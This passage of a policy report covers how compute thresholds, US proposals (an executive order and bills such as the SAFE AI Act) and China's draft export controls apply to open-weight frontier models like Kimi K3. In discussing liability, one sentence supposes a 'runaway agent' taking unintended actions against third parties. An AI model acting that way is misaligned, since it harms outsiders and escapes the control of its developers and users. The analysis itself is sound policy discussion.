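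A capable model can fall below a threshold based on training compute if it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND). Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so a model of its design would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens but would need about 160 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

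#### The US federal government

No federal statute requires developers to have a model approved before they publish its weights. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt. If so, the government gives the least scrutiny to the releases that nobody can reverse. The administration hasn't published the framework, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is still unclear which models the framework covers.

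Congress has several proposals before it. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It uses Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) for a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | How the government could stop a release |
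|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency, for 30 days with a possible 30 more | Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, unless it missed its deadline |
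| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe |

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. For open weights, it matters most whether these powers take effect before publication, since a later order can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability seems to fit a runaway agent better than the bank fraud, where the agent does what its user wants.

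Another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. It would protect federal agencies from flaws in those models but would not make them harder for abusers to get.

#### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and evading detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Some tools for finding vulnerabilities, which defenders also use, would need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the commerce ministry gave misuse by non-state actors as a reason.

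The draft also covers general models. ChinaTalk reports that exporting weights would require a licence if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked among the world's leading models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the first limit. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* explains that foreigners could still use such models through websites and cloud services. The rules would make hosted access the default for the largest Chinese models and let the government decide whether their weights could be exported.

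It is unclear how strict that step would be. The Straits Times reports that the government plans streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI. If the licence is automatic, the rules may change little for open-weight releases beyond giving the state a record of them. But a person briefed on the discussions told The Standard that, in the worst case, developers might have to maintain separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model.

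Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes includes licensing model weights for use abroad. Registration isn't a permit, and the bans and licences are still proposals. A source told The Standard that China expects to adopt them by the end of the year. Weights already public would be exempt, which, as ChinaTalk points out, gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the draft was still open for comment.
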